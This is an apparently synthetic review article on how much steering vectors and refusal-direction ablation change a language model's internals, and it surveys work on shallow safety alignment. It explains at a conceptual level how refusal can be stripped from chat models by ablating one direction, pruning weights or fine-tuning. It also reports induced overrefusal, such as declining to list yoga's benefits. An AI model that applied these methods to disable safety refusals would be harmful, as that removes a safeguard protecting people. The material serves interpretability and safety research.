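# How much of a language model's representation do steering vectors against refusal or harmful output change?

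## What a steering vector does to a model's activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change how the model behaves. Steering needs no retraining and little data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the traits that people have steered this way. Refusal matters most for safety. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that removing one direction from the internal state largely stopped 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests. Many people concluded that safety training changes only a small part of the model. Whether that follows depends on what removing the direction does to the rest of the internal state.

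### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a long list of numbers for each token, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In Braun's example, "cat" becomes token number 1777, that number becomes a list beginning with 0.41, and the final list gives high probability to words such as "sleeps" or "jumps".

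Most current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Each layer computes an update to the list and adds it to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every later layer takes its input from that total, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The total has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

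An activation is the value of this list for one token at one layer. Its 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as three numbers fix a point in a room. Lengths and angles also work as they do in a room, so the length of an activation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The individual entries have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and the model's weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. This is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions through the space rather than in single numbers.

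A base model has only been trained to predict the next token over a very large body of text, and it continues whatever text it gets. Post-training turns it into a chat model by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. The chat model follows instructions, answers in a particular style and declines some requests. Its input also has a fixed template, with markers around the user's words. Arditi and colleagues measured activations at the markers that come after the request, because the model computes them after processing the whole request and before writing any of the answer.

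### Directions and where they come from

A direction r is a vector of 4,096 numbers with length 1. The component of an activation x along r, written r·x, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it measures how far x extends along r. Cosine similarity is the same sum for any two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. For example, two directions that are not parallel span a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace.

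Researchers usually get a direction by difference-in-means. They run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used at least 30 pairs of matched sentences for each concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. To get a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average over harmless instructions from the average over harmful ones.

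The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets, intended or not. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in whether the model refuses them, but also in how dangerous they are. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name. A direction estimated from scattered data may also be inaccurate. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this on artificial activations in which they had planted a known direction. They measured the ratio of the squared distance between the two averages to the scatter within each set. When this ratio was higher, difference-in-means usually came closer to the planted direction (rank correlation 0.91). Across six real models and 38 datasets, the ratio also correlated with how strongly steering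 changed the models' answers (correlation 0.76). Steering may therefore fail because the direction was estimated poorly, so a failure is weak evidence that the model has no such direction.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is also an assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The survey lists cases in which models store a concept along a curved surface or across several interacting subspaces, and adds that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only structure that does so.

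### Adding a direction and removing one

Activation addition puts a multiple of the direction into the residual stream:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength, and the product αr is the steering vector. Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation already has along r and keeps the rest:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

For example, an activation of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions, with cosine 0.3 to r, has a component of 10 × 0.3 = 3 along r. Ablation removes that component. By Pythagoras' theorem, this reduces the squared length by 9, from 100 to 91, or 9%. The remaining activation has length √91, about 9.54, and points about 17.5 degrees away from the original. Ablation leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged at that layer.

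Subtracting 3r by activation addition would have had the same effect on this activation, but not on one with a different component along r. A component of −1, for example, becomes −4 under subtraction and 0 under ablation. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between activations and can be undone by shifting back. Ablation sets the component along r to zero in every activation, so two activations that differed only along r become identical. In that sense, ablation erases one number out of 4,096, while addition erases none, even when it moves the activation further.

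A cosine of 0.3 is very unusual between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, though it is common in three. If the axes are turned so that r lies along the first one, a random direction's cosine with r is its first entry. The squares of its 4,096 entries sum to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096, and the cosine has a typical size of 1/64, or about 0.016. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the general result that two random vectors in many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. By the calculation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), about 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three times the typical size, which here means within 0.047 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times the typical size. Ablating a random direction from the same activation would usually remove a component of about 0.16 and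 turn the activation by less than one degree.

This comparison makes the direction look somewhat more significant than it is, because real activations bunch along certain directions. Two unrelated directions taken from them therefore overlap more than they would if the activations were spread evenly over the space. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, matched the random baseline to the actual spread of activations in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Under that baseline, 95% of chance cosines fell below 0.07. At the token just before the model's answer, where the activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, that threshold rose to 0.41. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above the first threshold but below the second, so a cosine needs a baseline from the same place in the same model.

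Removing the component along r leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged, but it can still affect other concepts. Models appear to hold more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the directions for those concepts cannot all be perpendicular to one another. If a second direction s has cosine 0.5 with r, removing a component of 3 along r lowers the reading along s by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. With a cosine of 0.016, the reading would fall by only 0.05. Braun cites a case from 2023 in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests, as one would expect if the two directions overlap.

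The 9% figure describes one activation at one layer, not the whole intervention in the refusal experiments. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer, but they ablate its direction at every layer and every token so that no layer can restore the component.

### Why later layers may still change a great deal

A small edit to the activations may not have a proportionate and predictable effect on later layers, because layers do more than take weighted sums. An MLP takes weighted sums of the activation, passes each one through a non-linear function, and adds a combination of the results back to the residual stream. The function might, for instance, replace every negative number with zero, which creates a threshold that each sum must exceed to affect the output.

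Suppose one unit in a later MLP computes r·x − 2, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds 8 times the result along a direction w perpendicular to r. With the original component of 3, the unit adds a vector of length 8 along w. After ablation, the sum is −2, so the unit adds nothing. An edit of length 3 along r has therefore caused a change of length 8 along w. If the unit's threshold had been 5 instead of 2, it would have output zero in both cases, and the edit would not have affected its output. Attention blocks also carry the change to later tokens, whose activations depend on those of earlier tokens.

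*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment that gradually moved activations after the first layer from one prompt's value towards another's. The output barely changed over long stretches, then changed sharply at a boundary. These stable regions were absent in untrained models, and their boundaries grew sharper with training and model size.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations by a chosen angle in an early layer, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the activations had moved by the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect there, while larger ones had a lot. The direction also mattered, as rotating towards a difference-in-means direction such as gender moved the later layers more than rotating towards a random one. The model's output probabilities were up to about 70 times as sensitive to some directions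 as to others. An angle such as 17.5 degrees is therefore not enough to predict how an edit will affect the rest of the network. Work published in 2026 has measured how refusal edits in particular spread.

### Size, spread and dependence

Researchers need to measure size, spread and dependence separately. Size is how far an edit moves the activations at the place where it is applied. Spread is how much the later layers and the output change as a result. Dependence is how much of what the model knows goes into producing the refusal that the edit switched off. It is easy to mistake evidence that the size is small for evidence that the dependence is small.

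Two hypothetical chat models, A and B, each have a later layer that starts a refusal if the residual stream's component along r exceeds 2. In model A, earlier layers use a good deal of chemistry, law and common sense to combine what is being requested, what the result could do and who might get hurt, and they write the outcome as a component of 3 along r. In model B, earlier layers write the same component whenever the request contains one of fifty listed words.

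Ablating r is an edit of the same size in both models, and it stops both from refusing. The edit and its result therefore can't distinguish A from B, although refusal depends on a large part of the model's knowledge in A and almost none of it in B. The ablation acts after the upstream computation has finished, so it doesn't show how much computation there was. It does show that refusal in both models depends on a single direction, which is a weakness for anyone relying on refusal as a safeguard.

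Spread can vary independently of both. If only the last layer responded to r, ablation would change the first word of the answer from "Sorry" to "Sure" but leave nearly all of the computation for that word unchanged. If thirty layers responded to r, ablation would change most of the activations in the layers after the edit. Either case could be true of model A or model B.

When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in a real model, OLMo-3, the refusal rate on the test prompts fell from 0.25 to zero. The low starting rate limited how far it could fall. The model's scores on a test of moral judgement changed by no more than 0.02, and a classifier could still identify moral content from the activations without error. This shows that the model kept its moral knowledge after it stopped refusing, but not whether refusal had used that knowledge beforehand, since both A and B would pass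 the same test.

The word "shallow" causes a related problem because people use it to describe the changes safety training makes to output tokens, to weights and to activations. Evidence about one of these kinds of change is not necessarily evidence about the others.

### Reading a property and showing that it is used

To find out what a behaviour depends on, researchers need to look inside the model, and their tools differ in what they can establish.

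A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this distinction between availability and causal use as well established, and it is the most important one for discussing refusal. Barez and colleagues add that a sufficiently flexible classifier can succeed on accidental patterns, so they recommend training the same probe on random labels and checking how much worse it does. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that the classifier cannot pick up.

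Ablation can test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects. Researchers remove the probe's direction with the same formula, x − r(r·x), and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the information probably contributed, though the removal may also have disturbed neighbouring concepts. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because transformers often hold the same information in several places and the model may have used another copy.

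A sparse autoencoder finds features without being given a property to look for. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, which can reveal concepts that nobody thought to probe for. But the dictionary is only one possible decomposition. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, and a general feature may be inactive on an example because a more specific one is active instead. A feature labelled "refusal" is best treated as a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and checks how the model's behaviour responds.

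Interchange patching most directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. It copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two sentences, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence again but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the answer.

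An experimenter can also copy only the component along a direction, or within a subspace, and leave the rest unchanged. For a single direction r, this gives x′ = x + r(r·y − r·x), where y is the activation from the other run. Patching sets the component to a value the model produced for another input, whereas ablation sets it to zero, which the model may never produce by itself. To study refusal, the experimenter pairs a harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, copies from one run to the other only the part of the activation that tracks harm, or only the part that tracks moral content more broadly, and checks whether refusal changes too. This test can distinguish model A from model B, which ablating r could not, provided the experimenter copies from layers before the verdict appears along r.

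The result holds for the layer, token and prompt pairs that the experimenter chose. If copying has no effect at one layer, the information may have travelled by another route. A positive result shows that the copied part was sufficient in that context, but not that the model always relies on it.

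## 2023 to mid-2024: the claim that alignment training is shallow

The idea that post-training adds a thin layer to an otherwise unchanged model predates the refusal experiments of Arditi and colleagues by about a year. It was first a claim about style, that a chat model learns its manner late in training but draws on knowledge it acquired early. By mid-2024, researchers had extended the idea to output tokens, arguing that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Others applied it to weights and activations, arguing that training leaves the mechanisms for harmful output in place and teaches the model to bypass them.

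### Output style: a thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) named the idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Alignment here means post-training in general, of which safety is a small part. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should turn a base model into a good assistant.

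To test this, the team took a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta and trained it, without reinforcement learning, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and than Bard's in 58%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

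Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a partial or full refusal. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 malicious ones, and it did worse when the malice was implicit. The failures on implicit malice would be consistent with refusals that use only some of the information the model has, but ten prompts are too few to show this.

The bigger problem is that people who compare two answers may reward style over substance. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On new maths problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. The researchers also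 found that formatting errors largely stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Steady improvement doesn't prove that the ability is new, since the model may be learning to apply something it already had. The original hypothesis can't decide between these readings because it never says what counts as having a capability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) proposed a strict standard: knowledge is superficial if a base model can show it after training only its final output layer. Reasoning tasks failed that standard. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, saw no reason to restrict the term to the last layer and proposed a definition based on information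 instead. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ when it has access to θ.

In their version of the hypothesis, many tasks that need a very long program on their own need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team searched for short ones and used their lengths as upper limits on the shortest possible length. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2% on the maths problems. The unadapted base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

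Reaching a base model's best score could take a far longer program. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, maths performance levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had therefore made strong performance much easier to reach, though some of this effect may come from training on data for the same tasks.

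The part of the hypothesis that survives is about how much information it takes to adapt a model, which is different from how much the adaptation changes inside the model. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each is about 8 kilobytes, so it is also a short program. But the shortest programs in the study were mostly prompts, and a prompt can change the activations of every token that follows it. None of the study's tasks involved refusal.

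### Output tokens: the first few words

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". The team suspected that safety training had changed little besides these openings.

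The researchers checked this by comparing each chat model with its base model one token at a time. They gave both models the same harmful instruction and the same harmful answer, then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models' next-token predictions at every position, given the text so far. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each possible next token, weighted by the first model's probabilities, and it is zero when the models agree. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat model's predictions stayed fairly close to the base model's.

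A second experiment tested whether base models, which have had no safety training, would look safe if their answers began with the first words of a refusal. With no opening supplied, Llama-2-7B's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma-7B's to 85.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even the least effective openings lowered them to 16.4% and 14.1%. Text that starts by declining rarely goes on to comply, and the base models had evidently learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

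Qi and colleagues also explain why alignment training would be shallow. People writing example answers don't naturally start to help with something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical account of why early tokens matter. In their analysis, a small change in the model's scores for the next token affects its overall share of acceptable answers by an amount that scales with two factors. The first is the probability of reaching that point in the text. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer will turn out acceptable given what the model has written so far. They link the importance of early tokens to the first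 factor, because any particular short opening is more probable than any particular long passage. That can't be the whole explanation, since at any length the probabilities of all possible passages add up to 1.

The factor p(1 − p) probably matters at least as much. To illustrate roughly, if Llama's average rates applied to every instruction, p would be 0.314 before the first word, and the factor would be about 0.215. After "I apologize, but I cannot", p would be 0.979 and the factor about 0.021, a tenth as large. The outcome is nearly certain by then, so changes to later tokens have little effect on it.

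A safeguard that sits mostly in the opening of an answer therefore gives little protection whenever the answer starts without a refusal. Training can reduce this weakness. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then turns back to a refusal. This made the model diverge more from the unaligned model at later positions and made it more robust to several known attacks.

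None of this measures how much computation goes into the opening of a response. If the first word from both hypothetical models, A and B, shows whether they will refuse or comply, both will have the same peak in divergence there. Alignment that mainly affects the first few output tokens can still depend on much of the information the model represents.

### Weights and activations: toxicity in GPT-2

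Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after training it to avoid toxic text. GPT-2 medium is a small base model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation. The alignment training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference.

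Before training, they looked for the parts of the model that produced toxic words. Each MLP unit computes a weighted sum k·x of an activation x, where the key vector k holds the weights and so determines when the unit acts. The unit then writes the result along the direction of its value vector v.

The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activations, and it was right 94% of the time. They picked out the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe's toxicity direction. They then checked which words some of these vectors made more likely, and found mostly curses, insults and sexual terms. To confirm that the vectors affected the output, they subtracted one of them from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

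DPO then brought the score down to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic vectors. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99. However, the residual stream reaching the toxic units had shifted in a fairly consistent direction that lowered k·x, so the units were less active and wrote less toxic content.

This offset came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, although most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. GPT-2's activation function gives slightly negative outputs, rather than zero, for many negative inputs, and most units have such outputs at any moment. Multiplying a vector's shift by a negative output reverses the shift's direction, so the small contributions from thousands of units add up to the offset.

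If training had only routed activations around the toxic units, then making those units easier to trigger should bring the toxicity back. The researchers changed only the sensitivity of seven of these units, increasing it in the trained model without further training. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the change. For this model, that is good causal evidence that DPO bypassed the capability rather than removing it.

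The behaviour that alignment training instils may be just as hard to erase. Huang and colleagues trained models to behave safely, weakened that behaviour with other training, and then repeated the safety training. The models relearned the safe behaviour faster than they had first learned it, which suggests that much of what produces a behaviour can remain after the behaviour disappears from a model's output.

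### A small change almost everywhere

Lee and colleagues had shown that the toxic units became less active after DPO, but not how much of the drop in toxicity this explained. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) measured this in four models. The team, which included Lee, took each original model, set its 256 most toxic units to their average activation after DPO, and let the other units run as before. This reproduced less than a quarter of DPO's effect in every model: 24% in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

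The rest of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP units. Some units write towards the toxicity direction and others write away from it. DPO reduced toxicity where it lowered the activations of the first kind or raised those of the second, whether the activations were positive or negative. Only 52% to 58% of units changed in one of these ways. The others changed in ways that increased toxicity, so the overall reduction was the difference between two large, opposing sums.

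When the researchers set all four helpful groups to their values after DPO, they came close to its full effect or exceeded it:

| Model | Original toxicity | 256 toxic units changed | All four groups changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

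The scores for GPT-2 and Mistral were lower than those of DPO, probably because the experiment left out the units that had moved the wrong way.

Yang and colleagues still conclude that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", and the value vectors in their models also kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. But in this revised account, the mask is thin because training made slight adjustments almost everywhere, whereas in the original account training bypassed a few identifiable units. The revised account still describes a small change in the weights, but not a separate part that someone could find and remove.

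Neither study is about refusal. GPT-2 medium doesn't decline requests, and the toxicity scores mostly reflect offensive language in text continuations. A model can stop producing offensive language without detecting whether a request is dangerous, so these results may not carry over to the computation behind a refusal.

### Does safety occupy its own share of the weights?

Chat models that do refuse seemed to have a separable part responsible for refusal after all. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then removed weights that scored high on the first measure but not the second. Removing less than 3% of the weights made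 the smaller model comply with nearly all the harmful test requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests, initially 0.58, stayed above 0.5.

A model could lose a good part of its ability and still clear that floor of 0.5, because half of the tests offer two options and half offer four, so guessing alone would score about 0.375. A related method, which removes a few combined patterns of weights (ranks) instead of single weights, gave a better result. With up to 2.5% of the ranks removed, the model could lose most of its refusals and keep an accuracy of 0.58.

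The 3% figure covers only the weights left after Wei and colleagues set aside every weight that ranked high for ordinary tasks, so it is not the share of the model that refusal uses. When they skipped that step and removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, refusals disappeared but accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. The model also needed many of those weights for everything else. The researchers had expected some overlap, because a model has to understand a request for help with fraud and recognise that fraud is illegal in order to decline it. Their result shows that a small, specialised set of weights is necessary for refusal in Llama 2, but not that it is sufficient.

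They also tested whether freezing the weights most important for safety would preserve refusal during further training. Training on 100 ordinary examples raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests to 0.94. When they froze about two thirds of the weights, starting with the most safety-relevant, the rate still rose to 0.89. The team suggests that the new training created other routes around the original mechanism.

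Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue more directly against the idea that alignment occupies a separable part of the model. They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's in five Llama and Qwen models and identified the main directions of the difference. If alignment has its own subspace, these directions should matter for safety and little else. They then trained the aligned models further, on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the alignment directions. Compared with a random part of the same size, that part improved maths more but also increased harmfulness more.

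Training on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data raised the maths accuracy of Qwen-2.5 3B from 0.61 to 0.73 and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Removing the alignment directions from such updates lowered harmfulness but also reduced the gains in maths. Across the models, the alignment directions seemed to be directions in which any training has a large effect.

This fits the loss of general ability that Wei and colleagues saw when they didn't set the shared weights aside. The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a small part specific to safety can exist alongside large shared directions. Wei and colleagues looked for the part specific to safety and found that it was small, while Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the largest directions of change and found that they served many purposes.

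Ponkshe and colleagues make the same argument about activations, but with weaker evidence. They found the subspaces that held most of the activations for harmful prompts and for maths prompts, and the two overlapped considerably. The subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with the one for maths prompts. But such overlap doesn't rule out a distinct safety signal. If harmful and harmless activations spread along the same hundred directions but their averages lay far apart along one of them, the subspaces would overlap completely, and a linear probe could still tell the groups apart. Wei and colleagues found that probes on more than half of Llama 2's attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in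 June 2024 also has a large effect on behaviour, but because it is a single direction, a comparison of whole subspaces could easily miss it.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) state the wider hypothesis as the claim that some post-training changes a model's responses more readily than its broader knowledge and reasoning. They judge the evidence to be compatible with this in selected models and settings, but don't think it establishes that post-training affects only style, or that the core circuits for reasoning stay the same in every model. Settling this would require comparing one model's internals at successive stages of training, which researchers did with OLMo-3 in 2026. Ulurmak and Kurban accept that some refusal is modular in the models researchers have tested, but not that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

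## June 2024: one direction that controls refusal

While the search for a separate safety component in a model's weights gave mixed results, Arditi and colleagues looked in the activations. They first tried to trace the circuit of attention heads and MLP units that produces a refusal, but could identify it only roughly. In April 2024 they posted a preview of their work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, in which they proposed a simpler hypothesis: many different harmful requests cause the model to write the same feature into the residual stream, and the model refuses whenever that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

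The full paper followed in June. It reports both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

### How the team chose the direction

For each model, the team recorded activations on 128 harmful instructions from safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday tasks. They computed the difference-in-means between the two groups at every layer and every template token after the request. Each combination of layer and token gave one candidate direction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it had 160 candidates.

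Because refusals open so predictably, the team could compare candidates without generating whole answers. If P is the total probability that an answer starts with one of the model's usual refusal tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", the refusal metric is

log(P / (1 − P)),

which is positive when a refusal opening is more likely than not. The team computed it on 32 new harmful prompts and 32 new harmless ones, and chose the direction whose ablation gave the lowest average on the harmful prompts.

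The direction also had to meet three conditions. Adding it had to bring the average metric on harmless prompts above zero. Ablating it had to change the model's first-token predictions on harmless prompts by an average KL divergence of less than 0.1. (A two-way choice that shifts from 50–50 to about 71–29 has a divergence of 0.1.) And it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output might represent a word such as "I" rather than something more general.

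For Llama-3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12. Ablating it lowered the metric on harmful prompts to −9.7, or odds of about 1 to 16,600 that the response opens with a refusal. Adding it raised the metric on harmless prompts to 7.7, or odds of about 2,200 to 1. Llama-3 70B barely met the condition for addition, with a metric of 0.126, or odds of 1.13 to 1. The evidence that adding the direction causes refusal is much stronger for some models than others.

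For the validation and test sets, the team kept only harmful prompts that the model was likely to refuse and harmless prompts that it was likely to answer. Harmfulness and refusal therefore coincided in almost all of the data, and only experiments from 2025 onwards separated them.

### Removing the direction and adding it

The main test used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench dataset, none of which had appeared in the earlier steps. The refusal score was the share of answers that contained any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I apologize" or "As an AI". The safety score was the share that a separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified as harmless. Ablation lowered Llama-3 8B's refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and its safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The other models also lost most of their refusals.

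The two scores differ because a model can avoid the stock phrases and still give a harmless answer. After ablation, Llama-3 70B responded to a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that the Earth is an oblate spheroid. There was also a case where a model apologised and then complied.

In the second test, the team added the direction at a single layer while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body.

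People read the two results together as showing that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Neither test would be enough alone. If a model had several independent directions for refusal, adding any one of them might cause a refusal, but removing one would change little. Removing a direction that carried general information about the request might stop refusals, but adding it wouldn't cause one. A direction that passes both tests is a good candidate for the signal that triggers refusal.

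Adding the direction is enough to cause a refusal, assuming the rest of the model is working normally. The direction contained nothing about yoga, so the mention of strained joints in Gemma's refusal must have come from what the rest of the model had learned.

Llama 2 is a notable exception to the evidence that models need this direction to refuse. The team tested some models on 159 harmful requests from another dataset, HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. The ablated 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without this prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Giving Llama 2's prompt to an ablated Qwen 7B made little difference, and the rate stayed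 at 75.5%. Llama 2 could apparently still refuse by following an explicit instruction after it had lost the direction behind its default refusals.

An ablated Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so ablation didn't simply block certain words either. When given five requests and asked which it should reject, the ablated model chose the same three as the original model, though its reasons made little sense. This is a single example, but it suggests that the model could still tell which requests it was supposed to refuse.

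### Benchmarks after ablation

Arditi and colleagues checked for damage by running each model on standard benchmarks before and after a permanent version of the same edit. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, ARC has school science questions, GSM8K has school maths problems, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table gives percentage scores for the largest model in each family before and after the edit.

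| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

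MMLU scores fell by about half a point on average across all 13 models. Most changes on the benchmarks other than TruthfulQA were too small to distinguish from noise. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, whose maths score dropped from 48.1 to 41.8.

TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and 3.2 on average. The team points out that the benchmark's questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. One question is based on the false premise that the government is hiding the truth about alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, but the ablated version suggested reasons for a cover-up. Correcting a false premise isn't the same as refusing, so the direction seems to affect somewhat more than refusal.

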